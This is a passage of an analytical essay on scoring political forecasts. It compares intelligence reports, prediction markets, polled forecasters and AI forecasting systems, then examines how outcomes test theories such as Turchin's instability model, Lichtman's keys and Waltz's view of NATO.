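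The readers' third probability gives a better check because it combines the report with current events. It lowered the reports' average error from 0.416 to 0.394, closing about a fifth of the gap with the market. This probably underestimates what newer information contributed. A few readers can't follow the news on 30 regions as well as several hundred traders can, and they had to guess what a report would have implied about events its authors never saw.

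### Eighteen events out of ninety-nine

Far fewer events occurred than either the reports or the market predicted. The table groups the questions by probability and gives the share of events in each group that occurred.

| Probability | Reports: questions | Reports: share that occurred | Market: questions | Market: share that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
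| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Both halves of the table imply that about 18 of the 99 events occurred. Someone who gave every event an 18% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.15, though the 18% rate was known only afterwards.

Rough Brier scores calculated from the table are about 0.22 for the reports and 0.14 for the market. Calibration error was 0.097 for the reports and 0.047 for the market, discrimination was 0.023 and 0.052, and uncertainty was 0.149 for both. The market did about as well as the constant forecast, and the reports did clearly worse. Most of the market's discrimination came from the six questions priced above 80%, all of which occurred. News after the reports' publication may have nearly settled some of these questions by the time they were priced.

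Absolute error is a poor measure when so few events occur. A forecaster who answered 0% to every question would have had an average error of 0.18, far lower than the market's 0.302, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Stastny and Lehner say their conclusions were the same with Brier scores.

The researchers have no firm explanation for the poor calibration, but they suspect that the questions were unusually hard. Drawing the questions from intelligence reports may also have contributed, because these reports describe many possible dangers, most of which never happen. Political scientists similarly overestimated the likelihood of such events when Bright Line Watch asked them about threats to democracy.

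### Whether the readers were reporting their own views

In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) argued that the study had not measured the accuracy of the reports. Readers had stated their own forecasts just before estimating what a report implied, and people find it hard to put an opinion aside, just as judges can't fully ignore inadmissible evidence they have heard. Across 258 pairs of judgments, the correlation between a reader's own forecast and the probability they imputed to the report was 0.52. The readers whose own forecasts were most accurate also imputed the most accurate probabilities, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended on who read them.

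Mandel also calculated Brier scores for each kind of forecast.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast, before reading | 0.194 |
| Report as read | 0.252 |
| Report as read, with current news | 0.238 |
| Reader's own forecast, after reading | 0.150 |

These averages count each reader's judgment separately, so a question with four readers counts four times as much as a question with one. This is partly why they differ from the rough scores of 0.14 and 0.22, and the constant's 0.15 is only an approximate benchmark for them.

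The first two rows are the strongest evidence against Stastny and Lehner's original interpretation, which credited the wisdom of crowds. Five people working alone were about as accurate as several hundred traders. The traders also had advantages that the report writers lacked, because they could choose their topics, decide when to forecast and learn how accurate they had been.

The 0.150 in the last row is less trustworthy. Mandel reports a standard deviation of 0.355 with it, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. A standard deviation that large would require nearly every updated forecast to be 0% or 100%, which doesn't fit the earlier finding that updating improved accuracy only slightly.

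The original researchers replied that same year that a correlation of 0.52 proves little. If someone forecasts Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies out a weather site's forecasts, the two lists will correlate strongly because both have warm summers, even if the copying is accurate. The researchers proposed a better baseline, the correlation between one reader's own forecasts and a different reader's imputed probabilities, which bias can't produce. It averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so the readers' own views accounted for about 12% of the variance in the imputed probabilities (0.43² − 0.26²).

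That figure is imprecise because some pairs of readers shared at most a few dozen questions. One reader's forecasts correlated at 0.02 with a colleague's imputed probabilities and at 0.51 with another's. Even so, the reply answers the charge that the readers had mostly written down their own opinions, but it does not explain why those opinions were as accurate as the market.

The researchers also said they measured the reports as readers understood them, regardless of what the writers meant. By that measure the main result holds, since an official who took probabilities from these reports would have done worse than one who looked at the market price. But the study doesn't establish that the writers had worse judgment than the traders, or that it took a crowd to beat them. Much of the accuracy may have been lost when readers turned the reports into probabilities, since the readers did better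 when they answered a question directly (0.194) than when they searched a report for its answer (0.252).

Mandel proposed a trial that could distinguish bad judgment from bad communication. Analysts working in the usual way would answer the same questions as the market, some using only the seven official terms from Directive 203 and others giving percentages. If both groups were less accurate than the market by the same amount, the fault would lie in the analysts' forecasts rather than in the official terms.

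### When readers disagreed with a report

Readers usually moved their forecasts toward what a report implied, and this didn't help them. Of 153 such moves, 72 made the forecast more accurate and 81 made it less accurate. Readers moved the other way in 37 cases, and 32 of those moves improved accuracy. In one of these cases, a reader began at 60%, judged that the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%.

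Stastny and Lehner conclude that readers learned something from the reports apart from the forecasts. The reports explained at length what was driving events, and a reader could use that explanation to reject the authors' own prediction. If so, scoring only the forecast would leave out the explanation, which was the most useful part of the report.

The readers' accuracy may have improved because few of the events occurred, rather than because the report helped them. Since about 82% of the events did not occur, lowering a probability improved accuracy about 82% of the time, whatever the reader's reason. If all 37 moves were downward, about 30 would have improved accuracy by chance, close to the 32 observed. The published counts don't separate upward moves from downward ones. The readers had also just thought about current events, which could have helped them regardless of the report. A fairer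 test would give some readers only the explanation, others only the news, and a third group neither.

### What can distort a market price

An official who relies on the market instead of the reports is exposed to the market's faults. In a thinly traded market, the last price may be days old. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on US congressional races that August and found that 87% held less than $10,000. It warns that a modest bet can move the odds in markets of that size.

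Some exchanges reduce the problem with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe one that the Good Judgment Project used for contracts that paid 100 play dollars. A trader who bought 100 contracts at a starting price of $50 raised the price to $59.87 and paid an average of $55.02 each. In a randomized comparison, markets with this program were more accurate than markets where traders could trade only with each other, especially when few people were trading.

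Thin markets are also easier to manipulate. A campaign might buy its own candidate's contracts to make the race look close. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) reports that such attempts usually failed in laboratory experiments because other traders could profit by correcting the price. That protection works only if other traders are paying attention, which is doubtful for an obscure House race with a few thousand dollars at stake.

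A prediction market can be fairly accurate even when a few traders do much of the betting. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that 1% of wallets controlled 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket. In the market that Dana and colleagues studied, ten of 535 traders accounted for 44% of the shares ordered, yet its prices were fairly accurate. Markets are supposed to give better forecasters more weight because successful traders accumulate money and can place larger bets, but a rich newcomer with poor judgment has the same influence.

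Long deadlines distort prices even when everyone is well informed. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay a dollar in two years is worth about 92 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. A reader who took that price as a probability would wrongly infer an 8% chance of failure. Traders may also prefer small bets on long shots to tying up large sums on favorites, which pushes prices away from 0 and 100%.

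Fees have a similar effect. If a contract costs 95 cents and the fee is two cents, a trader who believes it has a 97% chance of paying out gains nothing by buying it, so the price stays where it is. An error of two points hardly matters at 50%, but for a rare catastrophe it could mean a price of 3% when the best estimate is 1%.

The most serious limitation of prediction markets for scoring political analysis is probably that traders choose what to trade. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) estimates that sports account for roughly 90% of trading volume on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of it on Polymarket. Few traders care whether a ministry will gain influence over a regulator. A scorer who uses only claims with an active market will grade analysts on elections, a small part of what most of them write about.

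The mix of questions also distorts comparisons between markets. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) gives average Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.119 for Hypermind, a play-money market, 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi. When Polymarket and Kalshi have the same mix of topics as Hypermind, they score 0.155 and 0.151, which removes Kalshi's apparent disadvantage. The report is Hypermind's account of its own performance, and the three sites had few identical questions, so its claim of rough parity is more reliable than its ranking.

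### Markets and polled forecasts

Asking people for probabilities and averaging the answers avoids some of these problems, since nobody has to find a trading partner or lock up money. The Good Judgment Project tested whether this method is less accurate than a market. It randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a play-money market and required them to state a probability with each order. This let Dana and colleagues compare prices with the same people's stated beliefs on 113 geopolitical questions. The scores below are half the published ones, which use Brier's original 0-to-2 scale.

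| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Weighted beliefs | 0.105 |
| Average of price and weighted beliefs | 0.105 |

The weighted version used the project's algorithm for combining forecasts, which here kept only the most recent fifth of the statements. Its advantage over the market price was small enough that it could be due to chance. Averaging it with the price improved more clearly on the price alone, which means the traders knew things that their orders had not conveyed.

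Weighted beliefs were more accurate than prices in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.116 against 0.136 (lower is better). Prices were slightly better in the second half, at 0.093 against 0.096. Even the first half usually lasted only weeks or a few months, so we can't infer from this experiment how either method would do in long-range analysis, several years ahead.

In the tournament's final season, Atanasov and colleagues compared markets and team-based polls on 136 questions. One set of groups was made up of ordinary forecasters and the other of superforecasters. The scores given here are also half the published ones.

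| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Weighted poll | 0.102 | 0.078 |

The difference between the market and the poll was not statistically significant. Superforecasters did better than ordinary forecasters by a statistically significant margin, with groups less than a third as large. When choosing a benchmark, the skill of the participants therefore matters more than whether they trade or state probabilities.

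A real-money market may do better than these play-money ones. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi ran one on 55 geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024, with about 300 participants in each of three rounds (*How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*). Their comparison with similar questions on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus suggests that a well-run market could beat polls, though they call the evidence far from conclusive. They also point out that the Good Judgment Project put great effort into its teams, even organizing meetings, but gave its market traders no financial reward for accuracy.

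Strijbis and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's best polling methods were more accurate than the intelligence agencies' classified market, which had over 4,300 traders. The project's forecasters were volunteers without security clearances. The classified market had itself been more accurate than the 41 reports studied.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 tested the large commercial markets against other forecasters on hundreds of shared questions. Democrats won both chambers. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final probabilities each source gave this outcome. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, so he is evaluating his own forecasts.

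| Source | Democrats win House | Democrats win Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (statistical model) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (statistical model) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist (statistical model) | 92–93% | about 50% |

Two models were more confident than the markets, and one was much less confident about the Senate. Morris adds that his model beat Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from August 1. Each chamber had only one outcome, so these daily wins don't count as 95 separate successes. Because Democrats won, any forecaster who had consistently given them a higher chance than Kalshi did would have beaten it every day. If Republicans had held the House, the same forecasts would have lost every day.

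*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket's forecasts for 415 House districts with those of FLIPR, the Silver Bulletin's model, on the day before the vote. Polymarket did better, with a Brier score of 0.0249 against FLIPR's 0.0285 (lower is better). The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. That calculation also treats each district as a separate test, which may understate the uncertainty. The three largest differences were all in North Carolina, which suggests that a single misjudgment about the state affected several districts.

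Superforecasters predicted the 2026 Senate races better than Polymarket did. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket across 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was undecided at publication. A Republican win there would have widened the gap. Good Judgment sells these forecasts, but it gives probabilities for individual races, so readers can check where the lead came from. In Iowa, it gave the Democratic winner a 52% chance, while Polymarket gave 43%. Iowa, Ohio and Michigan together account for nearly three-quarters of the difference in scores. In all three, the superforecasters were simply more optimistic about the Democrat, in a year when Democrats did very well.

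*Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* (Boniello, 2026) reports that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announced that market favorites had won 479 of the first 487 races and that ordinary people had beaten "the elites". A count of correct favorites does not measure how confident the markets were, and most of these races were never in doubt. In 289 of McClure's 415 districts, the two forecasts differed by less than 0.001 in Brier score. Mansour quoted doubts he had heard in Washington but gave no record of forecasts by the elites, so his figures don't show how many races they would have gotten right.

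There is less evidence about pundits than about models. The closest substitute is evidence about race raters, experts such as those at the Cook Political Report who sort contests into categories like "leans Democratic". Morris found that, over the campaign, they predicted control of both chambers less accurately than his model did. But the raters' scores depend partly on the percentages the scorer assigns to their labels.

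News coverage compares markets with polls more often than with written analysis. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported that markets had largely outperformed late polls in picking the winners of several key races. Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025) explains that polls and markets measure different things. If 51 of 100 voters are certain to choose one candidate and 49 the other, a perfect poll shows the first candidate ahead by two points, while a perfect market gives that candidate a nearly 100% chance of winning. It is fairer to compare markets with a statistical model that turns polls into probabilities.

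Markets also depend on those polls and models. Nate Silver, who runs the Silver Bulletin, replied to Mansour that polls and models had provided the direction and that traders had been smart enough to trust them. Yglesias (2026) had made a similar point in September in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, writing that markets didn't seem to add much to polling. This complicates any contest between an analyst and a market, because traders can read the analyst's published work too. If the analyst's argument persuades them, the market's forecast becomes harder for the analyst to beat.

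Prediction markets had some embarrassing failures earlier in the year. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Fortune (2026) reported that the Wisconsin candidate, priced at 95%, lost in August, and that a Kalshi founder responded, "5% is not 0%." That defense is correct but limited, and a list of surprises leaves out the favorites who won.

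Calibration across thousands of markets is the better test. Servan-Schreiber finds an average error of 2.0 percentage points on Polymarket and 1.6 on Kalshi, measured halfway through each market's life. These figures suggest that prices are well calibrated in general, but they are weak evidence about politics because 88% of Kalshi's 347,373 markets were priced between 45 and 50%, mostly short-term contracts designed to be close to even bets.

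### AI forecasters against professionals

Many claims in political writing will never attract enough traders or volunteer forecasters to produce a useful benchmark. AI forecasting systems could provide one, because they can answer any number of questions on the day an essay appears. Whether they are good enough depends on how they compare with the best human forecasters.

Between January and April 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, with a team of ten AI systems on 99 questions about politics, economics, technology and other subjects. It chose the AI team by its results on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the 99 couldn't affect the selection. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero means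 a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

The AI team scored −1.25 on average (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the professionals' lead was too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier AI team had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20.03 corresponds to an AI forecast of about 57%, and a score of −1.25 to about 69%.

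Individual professionals kept a clearer advantage. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every AI system. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The AI systems had only the last hour and a half, though their news was slightly fresher. The strongest AI systems mostly relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and developers have released better models since April, so current systems may well have caught up.

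An AI team is therefore already a demanding benchmark for short-term questions about the news. But the tournament's questions all resolved within about five months, and they included ones about Tesla's deliveries and the price of gasoline. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same systems would judge whether a treaty will last ten years. AI systems can also misread the resolution criteria, as some did in the Democracy Threat Index.

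An AI forecaster could remove one flaw in the study of the 41 reports if researchers gave it only the information available on each report's publication date, so that it had no advantage from later news. They would have to use new reports, because a model trained in 2026 has probably read what happened in 2013. Telling it to ignore that knowledge would repeat the mistake of asking Stastny and Lehner's readers to forget their own opinions.

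## Testing causal and conditional claims

A market price or an AI forecast can be a benchmark for the claim that something will happen. But structural analysts mostly want to explain why things happen, and a prediction can come true even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

### What one outcome can establish about a theory

In 2024 Donald Trump won the US popular vote by less than two percentage points. Suppose one analyst had predicted this citing inflation, and another citing immigration. Both would have been right about the result, but it would give no reason to prefer either explanation. Morris (2026), in *Why so much election analysis is basically useless*, argues that analysts can't rank the causes of a close election even afterwards. A different timeline for choosing the nominee, a smaller drop in turnout among core Democrats or a slightly worse Republican ad campaign could each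 have changed the winner. For much the same reason, *David Remnick writes* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objects to calling any one factor in that election "determinative".

An event supports a theory only if the event was less likely under rival theories. If the inflation and immigration accounts had both implied a 60% chance of a Trump victory, his victory would leave their relative standing unchanged. If the immigration account had implied a 30% chance, his victory would double the odds favoring the inflation account over the immigration account.

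A failed forecast can also be only weak evidence against a theory. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev 2020) compares revolutions with earthquakes, in that pressure builds slowly and somewhat predictably, but the trigger may be impossible to foresee. A theorist can therefore plausibly blame one failed forecast on a missing trigger, but this explanation becomes much less plausible after a long run of failures. Suppose a theory implies that a country under pressure has a 10% chance of revolt each year, while a skeptic puts the chance at 2%. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the theory would be 48% confident after one year without a revolt, and 15% confident after twenty.

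### The argument over prediction

Few political scientists foresaw the end of the Cold War, and it started a long argument among them about how to test their theories. The historian John Lewis Gaddis charged in 1992 that the main theories of international relations had failed a test that the theorists themselves had set by promising forecasts. J. David Singer, a pioneer of quantitative research on war, replied in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War* that it would be "unseemly" for researchers like him to withdraw from the discussion.

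The best argument for valuing explanation separately from prediction is that a good predictor may reveal nothing about causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent it. Similarly, the rule that beat Tetlock's experts by predicting more of the same would not help a government work out how to prevent a coup. Chance also affects whether a forecast is right. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) reports intelligence analysts' view that an excellent analysis can produce a wrong forecast and a poor one a right forecast. The analysts wanted reviewers to judge the reasoning in light of the facts available at the time.

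The best argument for demanding predictions is that people find explanations too easily once they know the outcome. Tetlock saw this in explanations of Gorbachev's reforms. These explanations struck him as an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people learn nothing from events, according to *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), a summary of one of his talks. Reviewing one's own reasoning is a weak remedy. Lehner and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who were 80% sure of a pneumonia diagnosis were right about 18% of the time, and another in which experienced interrogators detected lies no better than untrained students.

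Statistical explanations can have the same weakness. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The Perils of Policy by P-value*, tested two leading models of civil war whose variables were mostly statistically significant. One model never assigned a probability above 50% to a war that broke out. That threshold is high for such rare events, but the result shows that statistical significance does not guarantee accurate prediction.

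Defenders of explanation are right that the headline event is often a poor test of a theory. They still need to identify a result that their theory implies and rival theories rule out, and to write it down before checking the evidence. The result can concern the past. Turchin and Korotayev rely mainly on "retrodiction", or predicting past events that the theorists did not know about, because slow historical processes would otherwise take decades to test.

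### Reputational bets

Tetlock built a test of this kind into his study of political experts. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely an event was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He called these commitments reputational bets.

Suppose an expert has 70% confidence in a theory. The expert thinks an event is 80% likely if the theory is right and 40% likely if the rival is right, and then the event fails to happen. The theory gave that failure a 20% chance and the rival gave it 60%, so by Bayes' rule the expert's confidence should become

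0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 44%

If the event had happened, confidence should have risen to 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The calculation assumes that one of the two theories is right.

Most experts changed their confidence by less than this. Collins reports that after a surprise, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%, with some hedgehogs moving in the wrong direction. LeCompte adds, in a review titled *Expert Political Judgment*, that after a correct forecast, foxes moved 60% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 80%. The table applies these averages to the expert who began at 70%.

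| | Event fails | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 44% | 82% |
| Foxes | 55% | 77% |
| Hedgehogs | 65% | 80% |

The hedgehogs' uneven response is a worse problem than their stubbornness. Before the outcome is known, the event has a 68% chance of happening (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4). An expert who follows Bayes' rule has a 68% chance of gaining 12 points of confidence and a 32% chance of losing 26, so the expected change is zero. A hedgehog who updates like the average one can expect to gain about five points of confidence from every such bet, whether or not the theory is any good. Foxes learn too little, but the shortfall is almost the same after success and failure.

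Collins notes that few of the experts spontaneously allowed for the chance that their own theory was wrong. In the example, an expert who ignored that chance would have put the event at 80% instead of 68%.

Reputational bets need a written record because people can misremember their forecasts in ways that make a failure look smaller. According to Lehner and colleagues, Tetlock found that experts' memories of their own probabilities shifted 10 to 15% toward what had happened. Someone who gave an event a 60% chance may remember saying 50% after it doesn't happen, and so see little to reconsider.

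### When "it almost happened" is a fair defense

Experts who lost their bets had many explanations. LeCompte lists seven:

- the test was logically flawed
- an unlikely shock intervened
- the event almost happened
- it would still happen later
- politics is hopelessly unpredictable
- it was the right mistake to make
- it was bad luck

Any of these can be true, so they can't all be dismissed as excuses.

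The defense that an outcome almost happened is strongest when someone can measure how close it came. In 1995 Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%, and an expert who had given a yes vote a 60% chance could fairly cite that margin. The same margin suggests that anyone who was 99% sure of a no was overconfident. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock gave every expert partial credit for near misses, the gap between the hedgehogs and the foxes narrowed, but only implausibly large adjustments closed it.

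An expert who blames a failed prediction on "wrong timing" should name a new date, and the missed date should still count against them. Suppose a theory implies that a regime has an 80% chance of falling within five years, at a constant yearly rate. Under that theory, the regime has a 20% chance of surviving five years and a 4% chance of surviving ten, so the theory becomes harder to believe with each extension.

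Experts can fairly blame a shock for a failed forecast if they said beforehand that the forecast assumed no such shock, or if their rivals agree that the shock changed the outcome. They can fairly say that nobody can predict politics only if they gave cautious probabilities, because an expert who said 95% had already claimed that the event was predictable.

### What a conditional forecast measures

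A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. It suits claims such as Bullock's warning about premature preemption, but it can be scored only if the condition occurs. Comparing two columnists took 196 ordinary questions, and would take about 1,960 conditional ones if each condition had a 10% chance of occurring.

Even when the condition does occur, the score tests an association and not a cause. Suppose a fifth of crises are severe and the rest are mild. A government sends peacekeepers to 80% of the severe ones and 10% of the mild ones, with these risks of war:

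| | Without peacekeepers | With peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crisis | 50% | 30% |
| Mild crisis | 5% | 3% |

In a hypothetical example, peacekeepers reduce the risk of war by two-fifths in both severe and mild crises. But an accurate forecaster who doesn't know how severe a particular crisis is should put the risk at 21% if the government sends peacekeepers and 7% if it doesn't, because the government is more likely to send them to a severe crisis. An official who mistook that difference for the effect of peacekeepers would not send them. Asking about severe and mild crises separately would solve the problem in this example, but analysts rarely know every reason behind a real decision. Governments could instead decide some cases by lottery, but few would accept that in a crisis.

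Claims about the causes of past events use conditions known to be false, such as "if the war had been avoided." In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, first presented in 1990, James Fearon asks how such thought experiments relate to tests that compare actual cases.

Researchers can at least ask experts to estimate probabilities under altered histories. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a pilot project that did this for US–China relations. Experts from different schools of thought agreed that several supposed turning points had changed little, and their odds for events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan barely moved. These estimates are useful evidence about where experts disagree, but they can't be checked against outcomes because the altered histories never happened.

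### From near signs to a large thesis

Researchers can link conditional questions in a tree, with a large thesis at the root and nearer-term events on the branches. Tetlock gives the example of whether China will become more aggressive. Possible signs include a clash with the Philippines at the Second Thomas Shoal (a disputed reef in the South China Sea) and an attempt to interdict US naval forces.

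Forecasters estimate how likely each sign is if the thesis is true and how likely it is if the thesis is false. The table uses invented numbers and starts from a 30% probability that the thesis is true.

| Sign within a year | Chance if thesis true | Chance if thesis false | Thesis after yes | Thesis after no | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clash at the shoal | 50% | 20% | 52% | 21% | 12.6 points |
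| Interdiction of US forces | 2% | 0.1% | 90% | 29.6% | 0.8 points |

An interdiction would be far more dramatic, but it almost never happens, so researchers will likely learn more within a year from the question about the shoal. They can use the average shift to choose questions by their relevance to the thesis rather than by how easy they are to write.

A tree can also handle signs that share a cause, which averaging the Democracy Threat Index handled poorly. Suppose a clash occurs, and forecasters next ask whether China will send more ships to the shoal. The clash would make extra ships likely whether or not the thesis is true, say 60% if it is true and 50% if it is false. Seeing them therefore raises the probability of the thesis only from 52% to 56%. Someone who treated the ships as a separate sign of aggression would have raised it too much.

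The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that one clash may be a brief reaction to a local event, and that even several may not show that a country is aggressive. Tetlock agreed that they don't necessarily show this, but said they shift the debate one way or the other. How far they shift it depends on the percentages in the table, which are themselves opinions.

Tetlock wanted rival camps to state their percentages in advance. Each side would also submit ten or twenty questions on which it expected to do better, and a side would clearly win if it was more accurate on both its own questions and its rival's. Tetlock doubted that famous commentators would agree to take part, because their fans already expect them to win and the best they could plausibly do is keep the reputation they have.

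The root question may remain vague even if all the branches are precise. One solution Tetlock mentions is to have forecasters predict whether a panel of experts will judge, on a set date, that a country has become more aggressive. This makes the question resolvable but gives forecasters an incentive to predict the panel's opinions, including its mistakes.

### Turchin's decade of instability

Peter Turchin is one of the few structural theorists who have published a forecast with a deadline. In a letter to the journal Nature in February 2010, he wrote that for western Europe and the United States, the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability". Turchin and Korotayev attribute the forecast to a model in which three factors multiply:

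political stress = mass mobilization potential × elite mobilization potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilization potential rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person, when more people live in cities, and when more of the population is in its twenties. Elite mobilization potential rises when more members of the elite compete for limited income and government posts. Fiscal distress is the national debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. If debt rises from 50% to 100% of GDP and distrust from 60% to 80%, fiscal distress rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Because the three measures are multiplied together, a 30% increase in each more than doubles their product.

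Unrest grew after 2010, as Turchin had forecast. In US data that run to 2018, riots and antigovernment demonstrations became about ten times as frequent. Britain followed the same pattern. Unrest had been declining before 2010, so Turchin's forecast was more accurate than one that assumed the trend would continue. If "likely" means 67.5%, the middle of the official US intelligence range for the word, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.11.

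The support for the theory is weaker than that score suggests. The letter did not say how to measure instability. Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev chose riots and demonstrations as the measure. Peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, so much of the growth was in peaceful protest. Turchin and Korotayev checked their counts against an independent database, but only up to 2010, so the check does not cover the increase. Turchin did not publish the details of the US model until 2013, and its projection starts from data up to 2011.

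Descriptions of the forecast's horizon also vary. According to the 2020 assessment, the forecast was for the whole decade, not any specific year. Orlandi and Turchin (2025), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, describe it as a successful forecast of an outbreak in 2020. An early commentary, the Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?*, took the letter to be about a 50-year cycle. Turchin and Korotayev treat that cycle as a separate process that their model leaves out. It was also due to peak around 2020, so growing unrest would fit either mechanism.

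The rival view comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in 2011 that violence had declined. Suppose Turchin's theory gave growing unrest an 80% chance and a reader who expected the decline to continue gave it 20%. The growth in unrest would then raise confidence in the theory from 50% to 80%. But in 2010 someone could have expected unrest just because of the financial crisis and the spending cuts that followed. If that person gave it a 70% chance, confidence in Turchin's theory against this rival would rise only from 50% to 53%.

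Data from other countries favor this second comparison. Earlier peaks of unrest in France, Italy and Spain came at different times, but unrest increased similarly in all three after 2010. That suggests a shared shock more than separate pressures that happened to build up at the same time. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that such closely connected countries are not independent tests.

They also cite studies of about twenty historical crises that fit the theory. A crisis occurred in nearly all of these cases. To learn how often high pressure leads to revolt, researchers also need to study countries where pressure rose and no revolt followed.

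### Lichtman's thirteen keys

In 1981, the historian Allan Lichtman and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok published a system for predicting US presidential elections. It consists of thirteen true-or-false statements, or "keys", about matters such as the economy, scandal, foreign policy and the candidates' charisma. If six or more are false, the system predicts that the party holding the White House will lose. The theory is that voters judge how well that party has governed and that campaigns hardly matter.

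Allan Lichtman and Vladimir Keilis-Borok fitted their forecasting system, the Keys to the White House, to the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980, so only later elections test it. Lichtman was right in nine of the eleven elections from 1984 to 2024, whether his picks are judged by the popular vote or by who became president. In 2000 he picked Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency. In 2016 he picked Trump, who won the presidency but lost the popular vote, although Lichtman had written that year that the keys predict the popular vote. His score rises to ten only if 2000 is judged by the popular vote and 2016 by the presidency.

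Someone who named the leader in the final national polling averages would also have picked nine of the eleven presidents. Lichtman's advantage was that he usually predicted the winner months earlier. Several of these elections were so lopsided that almost any theory would have picked the winner. In the six closest (2000, 2004, 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2024), he was right four times under either standard, which is weak evidence for his theory.

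In September 2024 Lichtman announced that "Kamala Harris will be the next president of the United States." Both economic keys favored her party because there was no recession and growth had been good. No key covers inflation, and a rival theory that voters punish governments for high prices would have favored Trump. After Trump won, Lichtman blamed disinformation for undermining the keys' assumption that voters make rational judgments. The system has no key for disinformation either, and he had not warned beforehand that it might make his prediction fail, though his explanation may be true.

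### Waltz and Mearsheimer on Europe after the Cold War

Kenneth Waltz was the leading theorist of structural realism, which explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states. His theory implied that alliances fade when the threat that created them disappears. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he wrote, "NATO's days are not numbered, but its years are." He gave no deadline. NATO later fought in Bosnia and Kosovo, and grew from 16 members to 32 by 2024.

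Institutionalists think that organizations can outlive their original purpose because members value the rules and habits of cooperation, so they expected NATO to last. Gunther Hellmann and Reinhard Wolf set out the opposing forecasts in 1993, so this is a rare case in which a rival prediction was on record in advance.

A yearly rate makes it possible to score a forecast that has no deadline. Suppose Waltz's theory implied a 5% chance each year that NATO would collapse, and institutionalist theory implied a 1% chance. Counting should stop in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, because the renewed threat gave realists reason to expect NATO to survive too. Over the 21 years to 2014, NATO had a 34% chance of surviving under Waltz's theory and an 81% chance under the institutionalist one. Someone who began with equal confidence in both theories should now give Waltz's about a 30% chance of being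 right. Other rates would change the result, but this one seriously weakens Waltz's theory without refuting it.

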